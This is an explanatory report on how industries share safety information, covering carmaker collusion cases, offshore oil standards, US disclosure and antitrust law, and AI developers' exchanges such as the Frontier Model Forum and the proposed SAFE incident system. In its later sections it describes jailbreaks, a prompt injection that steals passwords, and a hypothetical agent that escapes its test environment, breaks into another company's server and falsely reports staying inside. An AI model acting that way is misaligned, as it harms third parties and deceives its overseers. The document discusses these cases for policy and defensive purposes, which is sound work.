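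US carmakers had a respectable reason to work together on smog. Scientists had identified exhaust gases as a major cause of smog in Los Angeles, and the federal government encouraged joint research. In 1954 the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA) set up a committee to direct the industry's work on smog on a "non-competitive basis". The following year the companies agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. A Chrysler vice president argued in a speech that the companies would solve the problem sooner by sharing what they knew.

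The carmakers also had a reason to go slowly. Pollution equipment made a car more expensive without making it faster or more attractive. The first company to install a device would have borne that cost alone and shown regulators that the device was practical.

A Justice Department memo set out the case for criminal charges against the carmakers. Phillip Burton, a member of Congress, obtained a copy and put it in the Congressional Record (1971). The memo quotes a DuPont employee's report of a visit to Detroit in January 1960. The employee wrote that the carmakers would install a device for the California market only after the state had approved and requested it.

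Fifteen states later made specific accusations in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970):

- In 1961 the companies agreed to delay a device that stops fumes escaping from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine. They could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models, and at least some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California.
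- In late 1962 and 1963 they agreed to delay an improved version that California had indicated it would make compulsory.
- They assessed outsiders' patents jointly, and agreed that if an outsider licensed one of them, the others should get equally good terms. An inventor could not easily play one buyer off against another.
- They agreed to limit publicity about their research.

The crankcase device cost the buyer only $5 to $10, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The Justice Department also alleged that executives had lied when they said it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The department said the companies fitted the controls only because businesses outside the car industry had developed similar ones.

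The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work the government wanted. Most of the evidence against them comes from their accusers. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) records that a grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. The Justice Department filed a civil suit instead in January 1969, and that October the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. The companies admitted nothing, so the accusations remained unproved. The Justice Department kept the grand jury's evidence, and others could obtain it only by showing good cause.

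Besides banning agreements to delay, the decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to relax these terms without the public consultation that the law required. A campaign group, the Center for Auto Safety, objected, and the court set the deal aside.

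The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) set clearer terms. Carmakers could do lawful joint research on pollution controls but could not agree to delay installing them. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. These terms lasted for five years.

### German carmakers and the size of a tank

Four decades after the US suit, German carmakers engaged in similar misconduct. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). They discussed a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue.

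The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but takes up more space. If every company fitted a similar tank, none had to worry that a rival would offer a cleaner car.

The agreement did not require anyone to break emissions law. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, said that the companies had avoided competing to "clean better than what is required by law", according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* (2021) distinguishes the case from the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests.

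Unlike the US carmakers, all the German companies admitted taking part. Daimler had revealed the arrangement to the Commission and paid no fine. Volkswagen also applied for leniency, while BMW argued its case before settling, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. The Commission had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It reduced the fines for all the carmakers by 20% because this kind of case was new, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*.

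The Commission accepted some of the engineers' joint work, telling the companies that they could discuss the quality of AdBlue and standardise the opening through which drivers fill the tank. A common opening makes the system easier to use and, unlike a common tank size, does not limit how well each company can clean exhaust.

The same meeting can cover technical and commercial subjects, and engineers may not notice when they move from one to the other. If one company says its tests show that a 20-litre tank is adequate, it is sharing a technical finding that the others can check. But if the companies then all promise not to fit a larger tank, they have made a commercial decision together.

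### Rules that suit the members: offshore oil

A safety body can also protect its members by setting standards that are easy to meet. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, writes technical standards and lobbies for oil companies. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department had turned many of API's standards into federal regulations.

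The presidential commission on the disaster objected to this double role in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report. An industry representative had told it that API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. When regulators adopted those standards, they applied the same weak requirements to the whole country.

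API had also helped to delay stronger rules. In 1991 the offshore regulator was considering requiring companies to manage safety systematically, from identifying hazards to training crews. API asked the regulator to wait while API wrote its own standard. That standard appeared in 1993 and did not cover drilling rigs, according to the commission's report, as quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. In the early 2000s API resisted attempts to make such systems compulsory, and the government did not announce a binding rule until September 2010. API also opposed changes to the incident reporting rule that would have helped to identify risks.

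Many of the same companies worked under stricter systems in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and company culture mattered, though other differences between the regions may also have contributed.

The commission wanted the industry to police itself through a body like INPO, alongside stronger government oversight. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that, according to the commission's staff, the new body would need the power to audit companies independently and to reward and punish them, and a lobbying group such as API should not run it.

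API rejected the criticism. Its upstream director accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" based on one incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). In 2011, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within API.

The Center only partly met the staff's requirements. It accredits outside firms to audit companies' safety systems, so a company is not the only one checking its own system. It also collects members' safety data and shares lessons from their incidents. But it has no equivalent of INPO's plant ratings, and it belongs to the organisation the staff had specifically ruled out.

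API has technical expertise, and companies may share more with an organisation they already trust, so the Center's position inside API does not prove that its audits or advice are poor. But a frank report from the Center could strengthen the case for a rule that API is fighting, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that has ever influenced what the Center publishes.

There is little independent evidence about the Center's effect on safety. API (2020) presents the Center as one of the industry's improvements since the disaster, but API created the Center. A fall in accidents since 2011 would not prove that the Center improved safety, because the government made safety management systems compulsory at about the same time.

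API's standards have remained under scrutiny. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated the disaster and made 16 recommendations, three of them to API. The CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025) updated the status of one of those three in June 2025, 15 years after the explosion.

### Warning signs

An outsider seldom sees a closed body's minutes, but the cases suggest several things that a regulator, insurer or journalist could check.

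One factor is whether the body also lobbies. API had to defend companies against new rules while writing the standards that the government based its rules on. The AMA coordinated research on pollution controls and also represented carmakers before the authorities that wanted to require those controls.

Another question is whether members may tell a regulator about a serious hazard without the others' consent. The part of the vinyl chloride pledge that has been quoted had no exception for danger to workers. A regulator can ask to see the members' confidentiality agreement, or ask them to confirm in writing that it doesn't prevent them from reporting a hazard.

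Products can also provide evidence of an agreement. If competitors introduce an improvement on the same date, or all stop at the legal minimum, they may have agreed to do so, although a common legal deadline or a shared supplier could be an innocent explanation. The pattern is more suspicious when a company already sells the better version elsewhere, as US carmakers did when they fitted the crankcase device in California first.

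Companies may also change what they sell without explaining why. Before the July 1973 meeting, someone phoned NIOSH because they couldn't buy vinyl chloride for aerosols. A NIOSH official, Dr Jacobson, told the companies that the call had puzzled him. Rowe replied that Dow no longer sold it for that purpose. If NIOSH had asked why, it might have learned of Maltoni's findings six months before Goodrich came forward.

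INPO is a rough test of these signs because many people consider it a success, though its effect on safety is hard to isolate.

| Warning sign | Cases where it appeared | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| The body, or its parent, lobbies for its members | US carmakers, offshore oil | No; the Nuclear Energy Institute handles policy separately |
| Members need others' consent to disclose a hazard | Vinyl chloride | Not for legal violations, which INPO must make sure the regulator learns about |
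| Members agree on a date or an upper limit for an improvement | German carmakers; alleged against US carmakers | No; its standards often exceed the law |
| Companies quietly withdraw a product or change its use | Vinyl chloride | Harder to apply, since plants sell only electricity |
| The public cannot see the body's findings | Vinyl chloride, both groups of carmakers | Yes; plant evaluations are confidential |
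| Industry executives control the body | US carmakers | Yes; utility executives make up the board |

Secrecy and industry control, the last two signs, are poor grounds for suspicion by themselves, because INPO has both and its supporters credit them with some of its success. Claims Journal reported that chief executives had to attend meetings about INPO's plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answered to their peers in private.

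The lobbying and disclosure signs are probably the most useful, because outsiders can check them before anything goes wrong. But they would not reveal every case. The German carmakers had no formal safety body with a constitution that outsiders could inspect, and the Commission learned of their agreement because Daimler told it.

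## What does the law protect, and what does it forbid?

Carmakers in the United States and Germany got into legal trouble for agreeing not to compete, but company lawyers worry that sharing safety information honestly is risky too. A warning to rivals could lead a regulator to open a case, give evidence to an injured person's lawyers, reach journalists through a records request, or look like collusion. US law addresses each of these fears, though usually only for one industry or one kind of information.

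### Punishment and lawsuits

No general US rule stops a regulator from acting on what a company admits, but Congress and the agencies have made exceptions for particular industries, such as the limits on the FAA's use of pilots' reports. These exceptions are safe harbours, legal promises that nobody will punish someone for a disclosure made under stated conditions or use the disclosure in court.

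Health care has one of the broadest legal protections for sharing safety information. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and doctors send accounts of errors to Patient Safety Organizations, outside bodies that the federal health department lists. These organizations study errors from many hospitals, and health insurers may not run them.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug. The hospital analyses the error for its Patient Safety Organization and finds that two vials looked alike and the ward was understaffed. If the patient sues, her lawyers can obtain her medical record and question the nurse under oath, but they generally cannot obtain the analysis. Regulators cannot subpoena it, and the public cannot get it through a records request. However, a judge in a criminal case can allow its use if it contains important evidence of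 a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

The privilege does not cover original records, so a hospital cannot hide a medical chart by sending a copy to the organization. Courts have found it harder to decide whether the privilege covers reports that state law requires. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* that such reports were not privileged, even if the hospital had also put them into its patient safety system. An industry that wanted both a privilege like this and mandatory incident reporting would probably need to keep a separate set of documents for each.

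AI developers have no equivalent privilege. A developer's lawyers may be able to keep their investigation of a failure out of court, but the developer usually gives up that protection if it shows the investigation to a rival.

### Public records and the INPO reports

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It doesn't cover records that only companies hold, so the risk of disclosure arises when an agency gets a copy.

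The leading case concerns INPO's event reports, which INPO gave to the NRC voluntarily on condition that the agency did not release them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear campaign group, requested the reports under FOIA. The NRC withheld them under an exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

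In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information companies had to submit. It created an easier one for information they volunteered, which an agency could withhold if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not release its reports, so they stayed secret. The campaigners objected that agencies and companies could now avoid disclosure by agreeing to call submissions voluntary. The court answered that FOIA did not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible.

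The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about grocery stores' income from food stamps, by dropping the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The result in *Critical Mass* would probably be the same today, but its distinction between volunteered and required information matters much less. Congress made withholding slightly harder in 2016 by requiring that an agency also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

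### ANCHOR-CI and its predecessor

Companies can also lose confidentiality by advising the government as a group, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and make their papers available. According to a 2024 CISA notice, every homeland security secretary had exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where companies and officials had discussed threats since 2006, from these requirements.

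The Trump administration abruptly ended CIPAC in March 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. A Federal Register notice of 1 July 2026 established its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience—Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and appoints its members, CyberScoop reported. Members are to review threats, discuss potential vulnerabilities and recommend improvements.

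Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), a summary of the notice, describes an advisory body that gives the secretary "group advice and recommendations". The open-meetings law covers such bodies by default, so ANCHOR-CI has CIPAC's main protection only if the secretary exempts it too. Before the launch, HSToday's *DHS Finalizing Replacement for Disbanded Critical Infrastructure Security Council, Sources Say* reported that there would be "some changes around liability". Companies therefore have reason to check the terms before discussing vulnerabilities there as freely as they did in CIPAC.

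### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

One US law, the 2015 Act, addresses all four fears, but only for technical information about cyber threats. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack, attack methods and security vulnerabilities, as well as "defensive measures" against them. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

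| Fear | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by a regulator | Governments may not use shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities | They may use it to develop cybersecurity rules, and unlawful activities get no protection |
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss suits over sharing that follows the Act | A victim can still sue over the breach itself |
| Public-records requests | Shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws | The exemption covers indicators and defensive measures, not everything a company tells an agency |
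| Prosecution for collusion | Exchanging this information, or helping another company deal with a threat, does not violate antitrust law | Price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and exchanging future competitive plans remain illegal |

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. According to Inside Privacy, a funding bill revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension ran to 30 September 2026 and was retroactive to the original expiry date. Companies that had shared information during the lapses were therefore protected, but they could not have counted on that when they shared it.

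*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a further extension of the Act to 11 December 2026, so it was still in force on 5 December, with six days left. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on government contacts with social media companies.

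The lapses are a rough test of how much sharing depends on the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Established members already have contracts, contacts and habits, so a new group of rivals might not share as readily without legal protection.

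### When does sharing become collusion?

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good results. The Justice Department can prosecute these as crimes, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

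Exchanging information is not illegal per se. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that this is true even of prices, and that the most important factors in judging an exchange are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

Sharing technical safety information usually carries little legal risk because it doesn't help rivals predict one another's prices or products. If a developer tells rivals that a certain input defeats its model's safeguards, they can test their own models with it. But if the developer adds that it will delay its next model until March because of this, it has disclosed a competitive plan. If its rivals then delay their models too, a court might infer that they agreed to do so. This risk is greater in an industry with few leading companies.

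According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in April 2014 that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" for companies that exchanged information about cyber threats for genuine security reasons. The two agencies share federal antitrust enforcement, but their statement does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, so Congress still added the antitrust protection in the 2015 Act.

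The agencies have since withdrawn much of their more general guidance. In 2023 they withdrew health care statements that many other industries had used as a rule of thumb. Under those statements, the agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Neither withdrawal cancelled the 2014 cyber statement, although that statement had relied on the 2000 guidelines for its method.

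No new guidelines immediately replaced them. The agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 and accepted comments until 24 April, according to the law firm Cadwalader. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked the agencies to apply the rule of reason to joint AI safety testing and to consider safe harbours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies were still updating the guidelines in July.

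Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but getting one often takes months, according to Just Security. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and reduces the damages companies can face if they notify the government. The act suits formal ventures better than urgent calls between engineers.

### The European contrast

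EU competition law has no counterpart to the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages companies to exchange threat information, but only in ways that comply with competition law.

The EU rules also cover contacts short of an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough for an illegal "concerted practice", and that courts may presume a company uses what it learns from a rival. A casual remark about a launch date is therefore riskier in Europe.

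The EU treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", which is why the German carmakers' deal on tank sizes was illegal. But it also gives companies a defence that US law lacks in this form. An agreement can be lawful if the companies prove that it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition.

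### Three exchanges between AI developers

Suppose a developer finds that text hidden on a web page can make its AI agents reveal users' passwords, and suspects that rivals' agents have the same vulnerability. A warning to the rivals very probably counts as a cyber threat indicator, so the 2015 Act protects it if the developer removes unrelated personal information. If the Act lapses, sharing the warning should still pass the rule of reason, but the developer would lose the guarantee that courts will dismiss lawsuits over it.

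Other weaknesses in AI models fit the Act less well. It defines a cybersecurity threat by the danger to computer systems and the information on them. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus may threaten neither. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's outputs, may also fall outside the definition, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but should be updated for distillation. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the new risks.

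An account of an agent's misconduct is riskier to share. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's server and falsely reports that it stayed inside. The developer writes to its rivals explaining how it trained the agent, which warnings its staff missed and why the monitoring failed. Antitrust law is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because these are technical facts about a past event.

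However, the company whose server was attacked might sue, and its lawyers could ask the developer or any recipient for the account. The 2015 Act probably covers the description of how the break-in was done but not the description of the staff's mistakes. Even where the Act applies, it only stops suits over the sharing, so the company could still sue over the attack. De-identification would not help much either, because a court can order a company to say who wrote a document. If the developer also sends the account to a federal agency that promises confidentiality, the FOIA exemption would probably keep it from the public, but the agency could still use it to investigate.

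A joint decision to delay a release is the hardest to defend. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk, because there is no agreement. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output and condemn it per se. The risk is somewhere in between if each developer separately hires the same auditor, who decides when to pause. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, checks and penalties for defection, would also help prove an illegal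 agreement.

Good motives may not protect an agreement that restricts competition from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

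On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies over an alleged slowdown agreement (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They would have to prove that the public statements amounted to an agreement.

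### The dispute over an exemption

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would extend the 2015 Act's approach to AI. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, distillation by companies in China and three other countries, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. Developers could exchange information about these risks and coordinate delays to reduce them. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and they would have to tell the Justice Department before any joint delay.

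Just Security argues for the bill, and its authors helped develop the proposal. It reports that staff at AI companies often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not working together more. It also quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is useful evidence that lawyers are holding back some exchanges, though it comes from people who want the law changed. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

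The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of unnamed antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

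Others disagree about how much antitrust relief the companies need. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that the law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead wants a narrow route for safety cooperation, with conditions that stop it from becoming a cover for collusion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

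Guidance would probably reassure engineers who want to share information about vulnerabilities, since that is likely to be lawful already. It would be less reassuring to companies considering a joint delay, because private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue. The bill would give companies a defence against such suits, but they might have to prove their good faith in court. Neither guidance nor the bill's antitrust defence would stop the victim of an agent's misconduct from using the developer's own account of it as evidence.

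## What do AI developers share with one another now?

In December 2026, frontier AI developers had one publicly known members-only channel in operation, run by the Frontier Model Forum. Three others were still proposals or plans: an AI-ISAC that the US government wants, an incident exchange drafted by a coalition that Nvidia assembled, and a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to start.

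### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its founders gave it the job of setting up a trusted way for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers only the Forum's six member companies. Before the agreement, the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' technical experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protections they needed.

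During that year, the Forum practised sharing material that members were publishing anyway, which was an easy start because nobody had to reveal a secret. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

Some of the three kinds of information that the agreement covers would cost the sender more than others.

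| Kind of information | The Forum's examples | What the sender gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in models | Jailbreaks, misleading inputs, tampering with training data | A weakness in its own product, though rivals may have the same one |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Mostly facts about the attacker |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously | How advanced its models are, perhaps before their release |

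Suppose a developer finds that a certain phrasing of a question gets past its model's refusal to discuss growing a virus. It can send the wording to the other five developers, who can try it on their own models. If it works, the agreement's nine permitted uses allow them to improve their safeguards and train their models against it. They can do this without learning anything about how the sender built its model.

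Incidents are not one of the three kinds of information the agreement covers. If a developer's agent broke into another company's server, the developer could share the flaw that let the agent out, but the agreement does not obviously cover an account of which alarms the staff ignored.

### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds covered. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None of these is clearly a finding about a model's dangerous capabilities, the kind of information members are probably most reluctant to disclose.

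The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. This may be one of the exchange's more valuable products, because each developer has to decide which of these questions to answer without helping criminals or annoying scientists with too many refusals, and it can learn from what the others decided.

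The Forum says its systems keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how. It also has not published the agreement, the number of warnings members have exchanged or any independent assessment. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications on the subject since March 2025: an announcement, a progress update and a policy paper.

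A raw count of warnings would prove little, as the cybersecurity feeds showed. Outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute to the Forum's exchange. In the US government's indicator exchange, one company supplied most of the data in 2024. If the Forum's exchange also depended on one or two members, it would be weaker than its membership suggests, and other members could free-ride unnoticed. It would also help to know how often a shared jailbreak worked on another member's model, and how long that member took to fix it.

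In November 2026 the Forum addressed the related problem that members may not agree on which jailbreaks matter. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's proposal for a common rating system, like the CVSS scores that security teams use to rank software flaws. It would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get help with many kinds of cyberattack would presumably rate far higher than a trick that takes an expert days and unlocks one answer. A shared scale could help engineers at other companies decide which warnings to read first, though developers would still have to apply it honestly to their own models.

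### Is stopping model copying a safety measure?

News reports in April 2026 said the Forum's members were using it to try to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, a purpose with a more obvious commercial benefit. The copying is done by distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers, often collected through many accounts. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so sharing information can reveal a customer who is doing this to several of them.

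It is unclear how much the members have shared. Chris Meserole, the Forum's head, testified that they were cautious on the subject, which suggests that the exchange was narrow, at least at the time.

There is a safety argument for sharing this information. A copied model can pick up the original's skills without its safeguards, and if the copier publishes it for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it. The original developer may have spent months making sure its model would not help with a biological weapon, and a rival could undo this work without intending any harm.

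A copied model that is merely good at writing software endangers few people, but it takes customers from the companies whose models were copied, so they would want to stop it even if it were perfectly safe. If members went beyond warning one another and agreed to refuse suspicious customers, the arrangement would also start to look like a boycott.

The kinds of copying that members report could help show whether their motive is safety or commercial. Warnings about attempts to extract answers on weapons or hacking would fit a safety purpose. If members warned about any large-scale copying by a Chinese company but not about similar copying by an American one, that would suggest commercial and national interests came first, since a model without safeguards is dangerous whoever trained it. The AI bill introduced in July distinguishes by country. National security could justify some of that difference,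 because a foreign government might use the copy. Still, the commercial motive seems stronger here than in the rest of the Forum's work.

Even if this exchange succeeds, it won't show much about members' willingness to report their own mistakes, because all of them lose money to copying and the information is mostly about somebody else. The exchange is more like a bank passing on an attacker's web domain than a nuclear plant reporting its operators' mistakes.

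### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The AI-ISAC was still a proposal in December 2026. Its members would include companies that use AI as well as those that build it, so a hospital might learn about a weakness in the model that sorts its patients' messages. The Forum's agreement does not give hospitals access to such information.

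The reasons for using existing ISACs instead of a new center are largely practical. Banks, hospitals and retailers already belong to ISACs, have signed their confidentiality rules and know their staff. An attack on a bank's AI agent is also an attack on the bank, and its security team would not want to decide during the attack which of two centers to call. A new center would also need money, and the federal government has stopped paying for the one that serves states and towns. The National Council of ISACs could pass AI warnings between sectors.

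However, existing centers would have trouble with some of the material. Their analysts are used to malicious files and domains, and may not be able to judge whether a jailbreak on one company's model would work on another's. The centers would also need frontier developers to send them warnings. A small AI team that served all the ISACs and had direct contact with the developers might meet most of the need without a separate membership.

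The government's arrangements are another obstacle. CISA has the closest ties to existing centers and belongs to the department that would lead the AI-ISAC. But Geller (2026) reported on 2 November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA has no visible part in that task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

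*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that recommends the government name AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools. It would also give an AI-ISAC a recognised sector to serve, as the ISACs for banks and hospitals do.

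### SAFE: a draft exchange for incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would deal with the incidents that the Forum's agreement leaves out. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched with nearly 40 companies in July 2026. By August, the alliance had more than 120 member organisations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened it for public comment on 4 August.

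Under the draft, members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, or exposes confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorized. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an event even if it thought its agent was in a simulation.

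The draft sets several deadlines:

- Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative limits.
- They would report on their repairs within 90 days.

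The first confidential report would be due two business days sooner than INPO's most urgent records. The public account would make SAFE less closed than INPO or the Forum, though the exceptions could allow much of that account to be withheld.

SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend common controls, which might include tests or detection rules that other companies could run directly. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that existing systems for disclosing software flaws don't fit agents, because there may be "no patch to issue". He expects the most valuable reports to be about near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. People outside the company don't normally hear about these.

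The alliance's template is NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything it does, is like a flight recorder. The comparison with aviation is useful, but a pilot who reports to NASA gets some protection from punishment by the FAA, whereas a company that reported to SAFE would get no safe harbour. The company would also have to preserve its agent's prompts, actions and permissions, which an injured company's lawyers would want.

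The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing to overcome this. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback", but companies had not yet had to submit a report at that point. The cybersecurity industry also mostly shares facts about attackers, while SAFE would ask members to describe their own mistakes.

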